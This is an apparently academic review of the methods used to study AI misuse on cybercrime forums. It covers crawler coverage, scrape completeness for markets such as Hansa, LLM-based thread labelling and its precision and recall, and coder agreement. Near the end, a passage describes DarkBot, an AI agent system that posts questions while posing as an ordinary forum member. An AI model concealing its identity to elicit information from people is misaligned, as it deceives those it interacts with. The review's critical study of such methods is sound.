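Dupont and colleagues used Flare's AI tools to summarise and translate posts that Flare already held, then coded the threads by hand. They also gave a language model each real username and asked it to invent a substitute with similar features. In describing this step, they do not name the model or say where it ran. If a provider keeps such requests and answers, it has a list linking every invented name to a real account. A short program that picks names at random would avoid this, and the new names would not be based on the old ones.

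### Decisions an ethics board should see in writing

Waldek and colleagues found it useful to discuss their plans with the chair of their ethics board before applying. Conway urges researchers to write down their ethical decisions more fully so that others can learn from them, which would help in a field where most papers do not say whether a board reviewed the work. For a study of AI misuse on forums, the application should record at least these decisions:

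1. **Purpose.** What the team wants to learn, why it needs forum posts to do so, and whether the project is independent research or monitoring on behalf of the police.
2. **Consent.** How the study meets each condition for a waiver, and what the team will do about members who may be children.
3. **Access.** Which sites the team will enter, what it will say about itself, and which entry tests it will refuse. If a company supplies the data, the application should explain how the company obtained it.
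4. **Payments.** What the team may buy, the most it may spend, and who must approve each purchase.
5. **Storage.** Which details the team will remove on arrival, who can open the rest, and when the team will delete its copy.
6. **AI tools.** Which models will process the posts, where they run, and what the provider keeps.
7. **Publication.** Whether the paper will name forums, alter quotations or give exact dates. Before publication, someone outside the team should try to trace a few quotations to their authors.
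8. **Crimes.** What the team will report, to whom, and who decides when a threat appears at the weekend.
9. **Staff.** How much disturbing material one person may read, what support is available, and whom to call about harassment.
10. **Changes.** Which steps require new approval, such as posting on a forum, adding leaked data or linking accounts to real people.

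## Collecting posts and estimating what was missed

A team approved to study a forum has to copy its posts, and every copy has gaps. A crawler, the program that follows a site's links and saves its pages, can lose its connection or its account. Members and moderators also delete posts before anyone saves them. Random gaps lower a study's totals but leave its proportions roughly right. If some kinds of post are more likely to be missing, the proportions will be wrong too.

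### Building and repairing a crawler

Hughes and colleagues describe data collection as an engineering project. Researchers first browse the site by hand to learn its layout, and save a few pages to test their software offline. They then decide which boards to copy, whether to return later, and whether to save images and attachments as well as text. Saving only text avoids downloading illegal images by accident, but it misses information that appears only in images, such as a price in a seller's banner or a chatbot's answer in a screenshot.

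CrimeBot, the crawler that Pastrana and colleagues built for CrimeBB, starts with a forum's list of boards and queues every thread it finds. It works through each thread page by page, then visits the profiles of the members who posted. It saves the original pages as well as the extracted text, so researchers can later retrieve details they did not think to extract.

CrimeBot also logs its errors. It can recover from a lost connection by itself, but a person has to step in when a forum bans the account or changes its layout. Without such a log, a team could mistake a week of failed downloads for a week with few posts.

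Few papers describe this upkeep. Hughes and colleagues list 27 examples of data collection from earlier research, and only four of them document maintenance.

### Matching the collection method to the question

In six of those 27 collections, researchers visited the site and manually copied what they needed. Manual collection suits a small, detailed question, such as how members explain one jailbreak to beginners, but it can't show how common jailbreaks are, because the researcher chooses what to copy.

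Two of the 21 studies used bulk crawling, which saves every page the program can reach and leaves the sorting for later. It needs little programming and is a reasonable way to preserve a site that may soon close, though it collects a lot of useless material. The other 19 used targeted crawling, in which the team writes software for one site's layout and extracts the author, date and text of each post during collection. Targeted crawling is the best choice for comparing boards or following a trend, but the team must adapt the software to every new site.

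The timing of visits also limits what a study can find out:

| Visits | Question they can answer | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| Single snapshot | What can a visitor see on the site now? | Posts already deleted, and all later changes |
| Incremental visits, which save only new material | How does the amount of discussion change? | Later edits to posts already saved |
| Repeated full snapshots | Which posts, listings or prices changed or vanished? | Anything that came and went between two visits |

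CrimeBot collects posts incrementally. When a thread has new replies, CrimeBot starts from the last page and works backwards until it reaches a post it already has. This is efficient for a forum with millions of posts, but it can miss edits to older posts. If a seller lowers the price of a Dark AI subscription by editing the first post of an old thread, CrimeBot will probably keep the old price. A study of prices therefore needs repeated full snapshots, at least of the threads that contain advertisements.

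At 12 pages a minute, a crawler needs nearly three days to take a single snapshot of 50,000 listings, and sellers can add or remove listings while it runs.

### Blocked pages and deleted posts

Many forums have defences against crawlers, and Turk and colleagues found that these differ in their effects. Some block access completely, which makes the missing data obvious. Others slow the crawler down, so a team may collect recent posts but run out of time for older ones. Some sites hide links or attachments from visitors who have not logged in, so the saved page can look complete when it is not. Nine of the 26 forums that Turk and colleagues scraped also had private content.

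Other posts vanish because moderators delete material that breaks a forum's rules against obvious illegality, so the posts that survive may make the forum look more law-abiding than it was. Some sites also routinely delete old material. Dream Market, a drug market on Tor, removed reviews after 150 days, so a researcher who visited once a year would have missed more than half of them.

A forum can also remove a whole section. Hack Forums had a board called the "Booter Service Bazaar", where members sold denial-of-service attacks. In 2016 a member released the source code of Mirai, a program that takes over internet-connected devices and uses them for such attacks. The forum came under scrutiny and removed the board soon afterwards.

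CrimeBot only started collecting in May 2017. Pastrana and colleagues recovered part of the board from another team's earlier scrape, but the rest is missing from CrimeBB. Anyone who uses CrimeBB to chart the trade in these attacks will undercount it before the removal, and could underestimate the removal's effect.

The same problem affects everything written before a crawler's first visit. CrimeBB's Hack Forums posts go back to January 2007, so CrimeBot could save the oldest only if they had stayed online for ten years. The problem affects posts about ChatGPT less on forums that the Centre was already visiting regularly in November 2022. On forums added later, the crawler could collect only the early reactions to ChatGPT that nobody had deleted by then.

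### The dispute over Silk Road 2

An incomplete scrape can produce a striking but wrong result. The FBI closed Silk Road, the first large drug market on Tor, in October 2013, and Silk Road 2 opened under new management a month later. Dolliver (2015), in *Evaluating drug trafficking on the Tor Network*, used a scrape from August and September 2014 to compare the new market with the original. Only 348 of the 1,834 listings in the scrape (19%) were for drugs. Dolliver concluded that Silk Road 2 was smaller than the original and not mainly a drug market.

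Aldridge and Décary-Hétu disputed Dolliver's count in *A response to Dolliver's "Evaluating drug trafficking on the Tor Network"*. Their own crawl in July 2014 had found 6,411 drug listings, about 18 times as many as Dolliver's. A separate collection by the independent researcher Gwern Branwen held more than 3,200 drug listings for each week of September 2014.

Silk Road 2 displayed a far higher total than Dolliver's. Dolliver noticed this and concluded that the administrators had "grossly inflated" the number, perhaps to reassure customers. The administrators of a criminal market do have a motive to exaggerate, but Aldridge and Décary-Hétu replied that such a bold explanation needed evidence. They argued that Dolliver should have scraped the site again or checked it by hand, because the results differed so much from earlier findings.

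A researcher could have quickly checked the scrape by hand, picking 50 listings from different categories of the market and looking for them in the dataset. If the scrape was complete and the administrators were lying, nearly all 50 should have been there.

Demant, Munksgaard and Branwen (2016), in *A replication and methodological critique*, repeated Dolliver's study with a second dataset because they did not have the original. They concluded that only a problem of method could explain how much the results differed. They put the number of items on the market at 12,259 or more. If that is right, Dolliver's scrape contained at most 15% of them.

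A random sample of 1,834 of the 12,259 listings would have given the share of drugs to within about two percentage points, so the small sample alone does not explain the error. The 6,411 drug listings from July would be roughly half of the 12,259, although the two counts come from different crawls. The 19% share in the scrape suggests that it missed drug listings in particular, perhaps because the crawler never reached whole sections.

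Nobody has established the cause. One possibility is that the crawler was logged out without detecting it and saved login pages instead of listings. *Analyzing Trends in the Silk Road 2.0*, an account of another scrape, describes the site as very quick to log users out. Demant and colleagues asked researchers to share their datasets and to report how many pages they downloaded and what errors occurred, which would make such failures easier to spot.

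### Scrapes of Hansa compared with the seized database

In the Silk Road 2 dispute, researchers could only compare one scrape with another. In *Measurement by Proxy*, Cuevas, Miedema and colleagues (2022) had something much closer to ground truth (independent knowledge of the right answer). They tried to scrape Hansa, another Tor market, 17 times between October 2015 and July 2017. Three attempts failed because of login problems, leaving 14 scrapes.

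Dutch police secretly ran Hansa for a month before closing it on 20 July 2017, and kept its database. They let the researchers analyse it on police premises, and according to the study's *Artifact Appendix* the team never stored the data themselves. The comparison had four steps:

1. **Check the database.** Hansa numbered its records in order, so gaps in the numbering revealed deletions. Fewer than 1% of listings and about 1% of reviews were missing, but 47% of orders were. The researchers therefore relied mainly on payment records, which were nearly complete from January 2016.
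2. **Match the records.** They matched listings by number, sellers by name, and reviews by date, buyer, seller and text.
3. **Measure coverage.** For each scrape date, they calculated what share of everything created on Hansa up to then the scrape had captured.
4. **Compare revenue.** They estimated sales from the scrapes as other researchers do, by treating each review as one sale at the advertised price, then compared the result with the payments in the database.

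On average, a scrape of Hansa captured 57% of listings, 63% of reviews and 75% of active sellers. Cuevas and colleagues estimate that all 14 scrapes combined still missed about 46% of listings, reviews and sellers, partly because none was taken between June 2016 and July 2017, when Hansa grew from 28,700 listings to 112,800.

The listings the scrapes captured also differed from those they missed. The median price was $30 for captured listings and $66 for missed ones, and the captured listings had more views. Sellers had hidden 20% of the missed listings but only 5% of the captured ones. The scrapes caught about 77% of digital goods but only about 35% of cannabis listings. If a market had equal numbers of each, digital goods would make up about 69% of the two in a scrape like this. A chatbot subscription would normally count as a digital good, so a study could overstate AI's share of a market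 while undercounting AI listings.

The scrapes gave a total revenue of $13.1 million. Using every review in the database raised this to $27.4 million, but the payments came to $50.1 million, almost four times the scraped figure. Figures for March 2017 show where the money went missing:

| Data used for March 2017 | Estimated revenue | Share of actual revenue added |
|---|---|---|
| Scraped reviews | $1,179,993 | 30.6% |
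| All reviews in the database | $2,548,941 | 35.5% |
| All orders, counted as one item each | $3,358,041 | 21.0% |
| All orders, with actual quantities | $3,711,904 | 9.2% |
| All orders, with shipping costs | $3,853,339 | 3.7% |

Missed reviews were the largest source of error, followed by buyers who left no review. Both make the estimate too low, so Cuevas and colleagues treat scraped revenue as a lower bound. Researchers still have to remove the inflated prices of out-of-stock listings. Sellers can also buy their own goods to earn good reviews, so even the payments may include sales with no real customer.

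Researchers cannot assume the same fourfold gap in every market. The original Silk Road reportedly pushed buyers hard to leave reviews, and Hansa did not, so the number of reviews on Silk Road was probably closer to the number of sales.

Before using the database, Cuevas and colleagues compared their scrapes with three other studies of Hansa and found that the results mostly agreed. In July 2017, for example, their scrape had 48,330 listings and another team's had 51,800. Both counts were less than half the number in the database, which included listings that sellers had hidden or deleted. Agreement between two scrapes is weak evidence that either is complete, because both teams can see only the public pages.

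The researchers also simulated markets that behaved like Hansa to see how much different scraping schedules would capture. Even at a page a second, a single scrape on a randomly chosen day typically found 14% of everything that appeared during the market's life, and two scrapes found 31%. These figures are low partly because an early scrape cannot include later listings. Each additional scrape tended to add less, and raising coverage from 60% to 80% took almost twice as many scrapes.

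When the crawler could open only a limited number of pages, using 75% of them for listings that already had the most reviews raised average coverage from 67% to 77%. This suits revenue estimates, since a few sellers had most of the reviews. It would work less well for finding early signs of AI misuse, because a new tool starts with no reviews.

### Estimating how much is missing

Researchers rarely get a seized database, but many forums display the number of threads and posts in each board. Pastrana and colleagues compared CrimeBot's collection with these counts on Hack Forums and found coverage of 96.1% to 99.8%, depending on the category. Deletions affect these percentages, and a high figure does not mean the archive has nearly everything members ever wrote.

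Coverage was lowest in the hacking (96.1%) and money (96.4%) categories and highest in gaming. The gaps were small, but they were largest in the categories a crime researcher would most want to study. Gaps like these matter more when the subject is rare. Suppose a team collects 970,000 of a forum's 1,000,000 posts and finds that 0.30% mention AI. If the missing posts are ten times as likely to mention it as the collected ones, the true share is 0.38%, about a quarter higher.

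Where a site gives no total, researchers can borrow a method that biologists use to count fish. They catch some, mark them, release them and later see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Two scrapes of a market work in the same way. In this invented example:

- The first scrape finds 600 listings.
- The second finds 500, of which 300 were also in the first.
- The first scrape therefore contained 300 ÷ 500 = 60% of the second.
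- If it also contained 60% of the whole market, the market has 600 ÷ 0.6 = 1,000 listings.

If one scrape finds 600 listings, a second finds 500, and 300 appear in both, the Lincoln-Petersen estimate of the total is 600 × 500 ÷ 300 = 1,000. The two scrapes together found 800 different listings, so they missed about 200.

The estimate assumes that every listing is equally likely to be found, which is seldom true. Suppose the market has 400 popular listings, each with a 90% chance of appearing in a scrape, and 600 obscure ones, each with a 20% chance. Each scrape finds about 480 listings, and about 348 appear in both. The formula gives 480 × 480 ÷ 348, or about 662 listings, when there are 1,000. The two scrapes together find about 612, so the team would believe it had 92% of the market when it had 61%.

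The method also assumes that no listings appear or disappear between the scrapes. If sellers replace 200 of the 1,000 listings, two scrapes that catch 60% and 50% of the market will share only about 240, which raises the estimate to 1,250. Failing to recognise a relisted product also inflates the estimate, because it reduces the overlap.

Finally, the two scrapes must be independent. If the second crawler starts from the first one's list of links, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low. The estimate also excludes listings that neither crawler could reach, such as those in a private section.

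Cuevas and colleagues tested three such methods on their simulated markets. The Jolly-Seber method, which allows for arrivals and departures, worked best with frequent, thorough scraping, when its average error was 0.08. When each scrape covered little of the market, its error rose to 0.40 to 0.50, and the simpler Lincoln-Petersen method did better, with an error of 0.22 to 0.36. The Schnabel method, which an earlier study of these markets had used, did poorly throughout.

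### What a methods section should report

Readers can't repeat most forum scrapes, because the site may have changed or closed. They have to judge completeness from what the researchers publish, which should include:

- the date of each visit, the number of pages requested and saved, and any long run of errors
- the date of the first visit, so that readers know which posts had to survive until then
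- the boards or sections that the crawler could not open
- how the team handled edited, deleted and duplicate posts
- a comparison with the site's own totals for each board, with evidence for any claim that those totals are false
- the result of a manual check, in which someone picks posts on the live site and looks for them in the dataset
- any estimate of the total, with the method used and the reasons for thinking its assumptions hold
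- whether the main result changes when the team uses only the boards with the best coverage

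## Finding and coding the posts about AI

A complete archive holds far more threads than anyone can read, and few of them concern AI, so researchers need a way to pick out the relevant ones. Any method will include some irrelevant threads and miss some relevant ones. Precision is the share of selected threads that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant threads that the method selected. Researchers can check precision by reading the threads they selected, but recall is harder to measure because the missed threads are among those nobody read.

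Accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, is a poor measure when the subject is rare. *The Use of Large Language Models (LLM) for Cyber Threat Intelligence (CTI)* (Clairoux-Trépanier, Beauchamp and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of 500 messages, eight of which mention a security flaw that attackers can exploit remotely. A program that answers "no" every time is 98.4% accurate but misses all eight.

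Researchers have four main methods, and usually combine them:

| Method | How it works | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | Finds threads that contain words on a list | Picks up other meanings of a word and misses slang or names that are not on the list |
| Topic model | Groups texts with similar content, which a person then names | Leaves many threads outside every group, especially on new subjects |
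| Language model | Gives each thread one of the labels described in a prompt | Finds what the prompt describes and overlooks the rest |
| Human coding | A person reads each thread and records what it contains | Covers few threads, and two people may read the same thread differently |

### Searching for keywords

Hughes, Collier and Thomas used all four methods on CrimeBB. They began with 13 search terms: "artificial intelligence", "LLM", "GPT", "Claude", "Gemini", "prompt", "Copilot", "vibe coding", "OpenAI", "model", "generative", "machine learning" and "AI". Vibe coding means having an AI tool write software from plain-language requests, with little attention to the code. They collected every thread on any board whose name matched a term, and the full thread wherever a title or post matched. The search covered posts up to 10 December 2025 and returned 808,526 threads.

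A list this broad favours recall over precision. "Model" can refer to a car or to a woman in a set of photographs, and "prompt" appears in "command prompt". On money-making forums, "GPT" can also mean "get paid to", a term for websites that pay people to fill in surveys. The team accepted "AI" only in capitals, which avoids many false matches but misses posts that write it in lower case.

They then removed every thread begun before November 2022, the month of ChatGPT's release, which left 97,895 (12%). The other 710,631 threads had matched even though their opening posts could not have discussed ChatGPT. The archive covers many more years before the release than after it, but this many early matches still shows how often these words turn up in other conversations.

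The date rule also removes any thread that began in, say, 2019 and later filled with jailbreaks. Hughes, Collier and Thomas assumed that forum rules would make members start a new thread for a new subject. A team could test this by searching the older threads for mentions of ChatGPT.

The list also has gaps. It omits DeepSeek, which Dupont and colleagues found named in 17 of 61 threads about legally available AI tools, second only to ChatGPT. The search would still find a DeepSeek thread if anyone in it wrote "AI" or "model", which is likely in a long discussion but less so in a two-line post. The 13 terms are all English words or brand names, but CrimeBB has posts in six languages.

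In their 2024 review of research methods, Hughes and colleagues advise researchers to state whether a figure is an upper or a lower bound. The count of 97,895 threads is neither, because it includes many threads that are not about AI and leaves out some that are.

### Grouping threads by topic

The team next used a topic model to sort the 97,895 threads. It worked much like the one used to compare languages on XIN. One program converted the threads into numbers, and another, HDBSCAN, grouped similar threads into topics of at least ten. This produced 122 topics, ranging from messages welcoming new members to particular types of crime. The researchers read through these and identified 11 about AI, which they used to chart how discussion changed over time.

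To test the topic model, the researchers took six boards devoted to AI on one site, where they could expect most threads to be relevant. The model had left 43.7% of these threads outside every topic. The other 56.3% were in some topic, but not necessarily one of the 11 about AI, so the charts include at most 56.3% of the threads on those boards.

A constant loss of threads would lower every month's count without changing the trend. But Hughes, Collier and Thomas point out that discussions of new AI subjects may be too small to form a topic. The charts may therefore show interest in a new tool starting later than it did. The researchers could have put each leftover thread into the nearest topic, but this would have made the topics less coherent.

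The program that converted the threads into numbers, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, by default ignores everything after roughly the first 200 words of a thread. Hughes, Collier and Thomas do not say whether they changed this setting or split up long threads. If they did neither, the model sorted long threads by their titles and first posts, and ignored any discussion of AI further down.

Mischinger and colleagues had a similar result with HDBSCAN on XIN. They tried four programs for converting text into numbers, and even with the best one, about 451,000 of 821,263 paragraphs (55%) fell outside every group. The worst, which was trained on English cybersecurity text, left out 69%. But when they read a random 10% of their final groups, the paragraphs in each belonged together. Topic models therefore seem fairly reliable for the texts they group, but a poor basis for counting how many texts concern a subject.

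### Three samples for close reading

The 97,895 threads were too many to read closely, so Hughes, Collier and Thomas drew three samples. The first was 300 threads chosen at random, spread across forums and dates. The second was another 300, chosen at random from across the topics in the topic model. For the third, they used gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small OpenAI language model that they ran on their own machines, to pick out threads about vibe coding.

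The prompt described five labels and told the model to choose one for each thread:

| Label | Threads | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The member uses vibe coding | 1,821 | 1.9% |
| General discussion of vibe coding | 432 | 0.4% |
| Vibe coding has changed how the member works | 244 | 0.2% |
| Vibe coding has helped the member overcome a barrier | 106 | 0.1% |
| Other | 95,292 | 97.3% |

Two researchers read the 2,603 threads in the first four categories along with the 600 random ones, 3,203 in all. They judged roughly 80% of the language model's selections relevant and the rest completely unrelated. They call this a rough impression because they had not designed the study to measure it.

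The finer labels were wrong for almost every post, so the team ignored them. If it had trusted them, it could have reported the striking but almost unsupported finding that AI helped someone overcome a barrier in 106 threads.

The researchers had tested the prompt on 100 threads and found the results acceptable. But fewer than five of those threads received either of the two rarest labels, too few to show how unreliable those labels were. Reading 50 threads from each category after a larger trial run would have exposed the problem before the full run.

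The prompt may also have contributed. The model had to choose the label that matched a thread's main focus, but also to use a "priority theme" wherever there was some discussion of it. A long thread with one remark about a changed working habit could get a different label depending on which instruction the model followed.

Hughes, Collier and Thomas chose not to keep rewording the prompt, arguing that researchers who do so without knowing why one version works better cannot properly defend the result. A team can partly answer this objection by testing each version on threads that people have already labelled, then checking the final version on a fresh set. A stronger model would probably also label more accurately.

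Neither change would fix the most serious fault in the sample. The prompt asked about vibe coding, which turned out to be a fairly small part of the discussion, and the model's selection missed other, far more common uses of AI that appeared in the random samples. Hughes, Collier and Thomas write that the model's selection would have given a "wholly misleading" picture on its own, although it looked like better data because its threads were longer, more detailed and more obviously relevant than the random ones.

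### Testing a language model's labels

*Assessing Crime Disclosure Patterns in a Large-Scale Cybercrime Forum* (Hoheisel, Junger and colleagues, 2026) tested its labels more formally. It used GPT-4.1 to label about 121,000 opening posts from a leaked copy of the forum nulled.io as benign, grey, crime-related or unclear. Grey posts do not clearly break the law but might help someone who does. A study of AI misuse needs a similar category, because a request for a script that sends bulk email could come from a fraudster or a shopkeeper.

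Four researchers labelled 100 posts by hand and discussed the ones they substantially disagreed on. GPT-4.1 matched their final labels in 83% of cases. Because the sample was only 100 posts, the true figure could plausibly be from about 74% to 89%. The researchers also ran the model ten times on another 100 threads, and two runs agreed on 95% of the labels on average. This shows that the model was consistent, but it could have made the same mistakes in every run.

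Results from short texts may not hold for whole threads. *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) argues that language models have scored well on security texts partly because researchers tested them on very short ones. Hoheisel and colleagues labelled only opening posts, so their 83% is weak evidence of how well the same model would handle a thread with 50 replies.

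Programs trained on one criminal forum can also be less accurate on others. Hughes and colleagues describe earlier research in which this often happened with programs trained to recognise products, partly because each forum had its own vocabulary. Researchers should therefore hand-label some threads from every forum they study.

### How much the language model could have missed

The 80% figure is the precision of gpt-oss-20b's selection, not its recall. To estimate recall, researchers have to read a random sample of the threads the model rejected. The following calculation uses an invented result to illustrate this.

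Suppose coders read 300 random threads from the 95,292 rejected ones and find none about vibe coding. If a share *p* of the rejected threads were relevant, the chance of drawing 300 irrelevant ones would be about (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%. At 95% confidence, the rejected set could still hold up to about 950 relevant threads.

The model's true finds number about 2,080, which is 80% of 2,603. Recall could then be as low as 2,080 ÷ (2,080 + 950), or 69%, even though the coders had found no mistakes. If they did find some, the possible loss would grow quickly:

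| Relevant threads among 300 rejected ones | Best estimate of threads missed | Upper limit at 95% confidence | Lowest recall at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 950 | 69% |
| 1 | 320 | 1,500 | 58% |
| 3 | 950 | 2,440 | 46% |
| 10 | 3,180 | 5,330 | 28% |

To bring the upper limit down to 200 missed threads, coders would have to read about 1,430 rejected threads and find nothing relevant. They could reduce this work by reading more of the rejected threads that mention coding tools, where mistakes are more likely, and fewer of the others. They would then have to weight the two groups by size when calculating the total.

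A result of zero would be implausible if "relevant" meant any use of AI, because the real random samples contained common uses that the model had not selected. The calculation also leaves out threads that the keyword search missed, so recall for the whole archive would be lower.

### From 12,707 threads to 163

Dupont and colleagues asked Flare's AI search tool about AI "and its malicious uses" instead of searching with a word list. The tool returned 12,707 threads, of which they kept 163. They judged relevance from summaries written by another Flare tool, each about six sentences long.

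They defend the use of Flare's tools by citing the evaluation by Clairoux-Trépanier and colleagues, which found an average accuracy of 96.23% and an average precision of 90%. But that evaluation tested how well GPT-3.5 summarised more than 700 daily conversations from three forums and answered questions about them, such as whether someone was selling something. It did not test whether a search of Flare's whole database finds the relevant threads.

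Dupont and colleagues do not mention the evaluation's recall figures. Recall averaged 88.2% but was only 67.6% for conversations about attacks on critical infrastructure, partly because the term was hard to define. "Malicious uses" of AI is at least as vague. The evaluation was also not independent, since three of its six authors worked for Flare and one of them, Serge-Olivier Paquette, is also an author of the study that cites it.

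The model's precision would probably be lower in everyday use, because the evaluators added conversations until each yes-or-no question had at least 50 conversations with each answer. In their sample, 102 of 617 conversations concerned attacks on critical infrastructure. The model found 69 of them and wrongly flagged 12 of the other 515, a precision of 85%. If only 1% of conversations concerned such attacks, the same error rates would give a precision of about 23%. A search for a rare use of AI has the same problem, so someone has to read the results.

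The summaries were more reliable. Coders judged 98.8% of 500 to be accurate, but occasionally noticed that one had left out important information. If the summary of a long thread about stolen passwords omitted the one useful exchange about a chatbot, Dupont and colleagues would have discarded the thread.

### What the exclusions remove

The drop from 12,707 threads to 163 is not a measure of how badly the search tool performed, because Dupont and colleagues also removed relevant threads on purpose. They had three exclusion rules:

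- **Sexual images.** They left out discussions of using AI to make pornography or intimate images of people without consent, partly because these seemed peripheral to how innovations spread among cybercriminals.
- **Investment schemes.** They left out discussions of AI that supposedly makes cryptocurrency trading reliably profitable, which they thought were mostly attempts to cheat other offenders.
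- **Lists of tools.** They left out long lists of free AI tools, some with up to 500 entries, because these did not assess whether a tool was useful for crime.

The third rule does little harm, but the first two exclude some kinds of AI misuse. Someone who makes a fake nude of a real person has used AI to do harm, whatever their technical skill. A fake trading program may contain no AI, but its seller is still using the promise of AI to defraud buyers.

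These choices limit the study's main conclusion, that offenders were still at a stage of "experimental curiosity" in early 2025. Making sexual images needs no malware and little expertise, so people may have adopted AI for it sooner than for hacking. The conclusion applies to the remaining hacking and fraud discussions, not to cybercrime as a whole. The study also can't show which crimes AI is used for most, because the researchers removed two types of crime before counting.

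The paper does not report how many threads each of its three rules removed, so readers cannot tell how much the exclusions affect the result. Publishing those counts would have solved this without coding the excluded threads.

Dupont and colleagues also support their conclusion by comparing their small dataset with a starting pool of 692,333 posts. The 2,264 messages they kept are 0.33% of that pool, but they had already applied the exclusions, so this is not the share of posts about malicious AI. It is also unclear what the pool contains. The study covers seven months, but Flare would collect 692,333 posts in less than five days at the rate they give for November 2025, about 150,000 a day.

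### Coding and agreement between coders

Coding means attaching short labels to a text, such as "asks for free access" or "doubts that the tool works", and then grouping related labels into themes. Hughes, Collier and Thomas developed their labels while reading, which let them notice uses of AI they had not expected. One of them also spent about five hours reading the copied forums in their original layout.

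Dupont and colleagues began with Rogers's stages of adoption and added codes as patterns emerged, ending with 16. Starting from a theory makes results easier to compare with other research, but it can lead coders to mistake idle talk for a stage of adoption. They grouped the codes into six themes and left two of them, curiosity and learning, out of the article, which therefore omits some of what they found about how beginners learn with AI.

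Neither study reports how often its coders agreed. Many qualitative researchers consider this unnecessary because they regard themes as interpretations that develop through reading and discussion. That position is fair when a paper only describes what members say, but harder to defend when it gives percentages, as Dupont and colleagues do for the level of expertise in their threads. They admit that the rating is subjective and meant only to give a broad picture. A second person could have rated 50 of the threads without seeing the first ratings, to check how much the results depend on the rater.

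Percentage agreement can also mislead when a code is rare. Suppose two coders read 100 threads and each marks five as reports of successful AI use, with two in common. They agree on 94 threads, including 92 that neither marked, but on only two of the eight that at least one of them marked.

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

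Here, chance agreement is 0.05² + 0.95² = 0.905, so kappa is (0.94 − 0.905) ÷ 0.095, or about 0.37. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

Correcting for chance also makes the agreement reported by Clairoux-Trépanier and colleagues less impressive. Their two coders recorded whether they accepted each of GPT-3.5's answers, and agreed 95.05% of the time on average. If each accepted about 96% of the answers, they would have agreed about 92% of the time by chance. This is a rough calculation, since the paper does not give each coder's acceptance rate.

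### Systems that label clusters or question members

Newer systems automate more of this work, but their developers still rely on people to check it. *Can We Unmask the Underground?* (2026) describes HADES, which groups forum users and has a language model name each group's main theme. The developers repeated the naming five times for each group, with 20 different users each time. One person then judged whether the names fitted. Repeating the naming tests its consistency, but we can't tell from one evaluator whether a second would have agreed.

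*Towards Automated Cyber Threat Intelligence Elicitation in Underground Forums* (Bossi, Saccani and colleagues, 2026) describes DarkBot, a system of 11 AI agents that reads forum threads and posts questions in them while posing as an ordinary member. One agent decides whether a thread is worth joining. In a test on texts from the dark web, it accepted 91.5% of those about hacking.

Another agent, which identifies attack techniques, did much worse. It extracted 2,479 techniques from 105 expert-labelled security reports, with a precision of 19% and a recall of 46.4%. About four in five of the techniques it reported were wrong, and it missed more than half of the real ones. An older program that did not use a language model had similar precision and a recall of only 15.8%. Because the agent made so many errors, Bossi and colleagues had a person check the techniques when they measured how much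 DarkBot had learned from its questions. Otherwise, DarkBot could have scored better just by asking more questions, because every reply gave the agent another chance to report a technique that wasn't there.

DarkBot also changes the forums it is used to study. Bossi and colleagues posted the same 20 topics on Dread and BlackHatWorld, a forum about online marketing, and let DarkBot join only one copy of each. Over seven days, the human replies in the threads DarkBot joined contained an average of 3.85 more pieces of threat intelligence than those in the other copies. In one of DarkBot's threads, a member explained how they used Gemini to solve audio CAPTCHAs and create GitHub accounts in bulk. Nothing similar appeared in the matching thread.

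Using a bot to ask forum members for more detail may be useful to a security team, but it complicates a study of how often members discuss AI misuse. The Gemini post probably exists only because DarkBot asked for more detail. DarkBot also published 213 messages in 104 other conversations, most of them on the same two forums. Anyone who scrapes these forums later will collect the bot's questions as if members had written them, unless Bossi and colleagues tell other researchers which accounts to remove.

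## Detecting deception and checking posts against outside evidence

Forum members mistook DarkBot for an ordinary member and answered its questions. A coder can make the same mistake, because reading a post carefully reveals its claims but not whether they are true or who wrote them.

Hand-labelling was the most common source of ground truth in the articles Hughes and colleagues reviewed. These labels can only show whether a program classifies posts as a person would. If a seller advertises a chatbot that does not exist, a person and the program can both correctly label the post an advertisement, and the study will still count a product that nobody could use.

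### Who has reason to mislead

Members of criminal markets call a seller who takes payment and delivers nothing a "ripper". Other sellers cheat buyers through the product itself. In *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver* (2009), Herley and Florêncio of Microsoft describe phishing kits with hidden code that sent each stolen password to the kit's author as well as to the buyer. They also describe a chat channel whose commands for checking stolen card numbers did not work as advertised. The administrator may have offered the commands only to collect the numbers that members typed in.

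The proof sellers post is often worthless. One seller posted a screenshot of a hacked bank account containing $21,431.18, but anyone with an image editor could have made the screenshot. Advertisements for Dark AI use the same kind of proof. In *Malla*, Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) collected 45 prompts from screenshots and demonstrations in such advertisements. A seller could produce the same screenshot by asking an ordinary chatbot and changing the name at the top of the window.

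Vendors can also praise themselves from second accounts. *Then and Now*, by Allodi, Corradin and Massacci, examines Carders.de, a German forum for stolen cards, where moderators had banned 148 of the 2,908 accounts in the trading sections as duplicates. Nobody knows how many duplicates they missed. Rippers also benefit from attacking honest sellers, because a good reputation gives a seller less advantage when nobody can trust it.

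Researchers can look for duplicate accounts by comparing writing styles. Hughes and colleagues describe a study that used word choice, sentence structure and slang to link accounts run by the same person. This method will probably work less well as more members write with chatbots, since a vendor can ask a chatbot for ten reviews in ten different styles.

Members who want status or customers exaggerate, while skilled offenders tend to keep their best methods private. These two biases do not cancel out, since public threads may end up with both too many dramatic claims about AI and too few of the dull methods that make money.

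Some of the people asking questions are not offenders. Security analysts keep up false personas, and police sometimes run whole sites, as Dutch police did with Hansa. Allodi and colleagues joined a Russian market in 2011 and stayed undercover for about three years. Lin and colleagues approached Dark AI sellers as customers. When they asked what one product, DarkBERT, could do, its seller grew suspicious and refused to sell. A thread full of such questions may partly reflect researchers' interest in Dark AI.

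Infiltrators could also lie to damage a market. Franklin and colleagues proposed this in 2007, and Herley and Florêncio give an example. Suppose thieves spend $1.00 to obtain each card number and sell it for $1.25, and buyers make $1.50 from it on average. If police add one worthless number for every real one, the average value to a buyer falls to $0.75. That is less than the thief's cost, so trade stops. A researcher who copied the market's listings during such an operation would record twice as many cards for sale as there really were.

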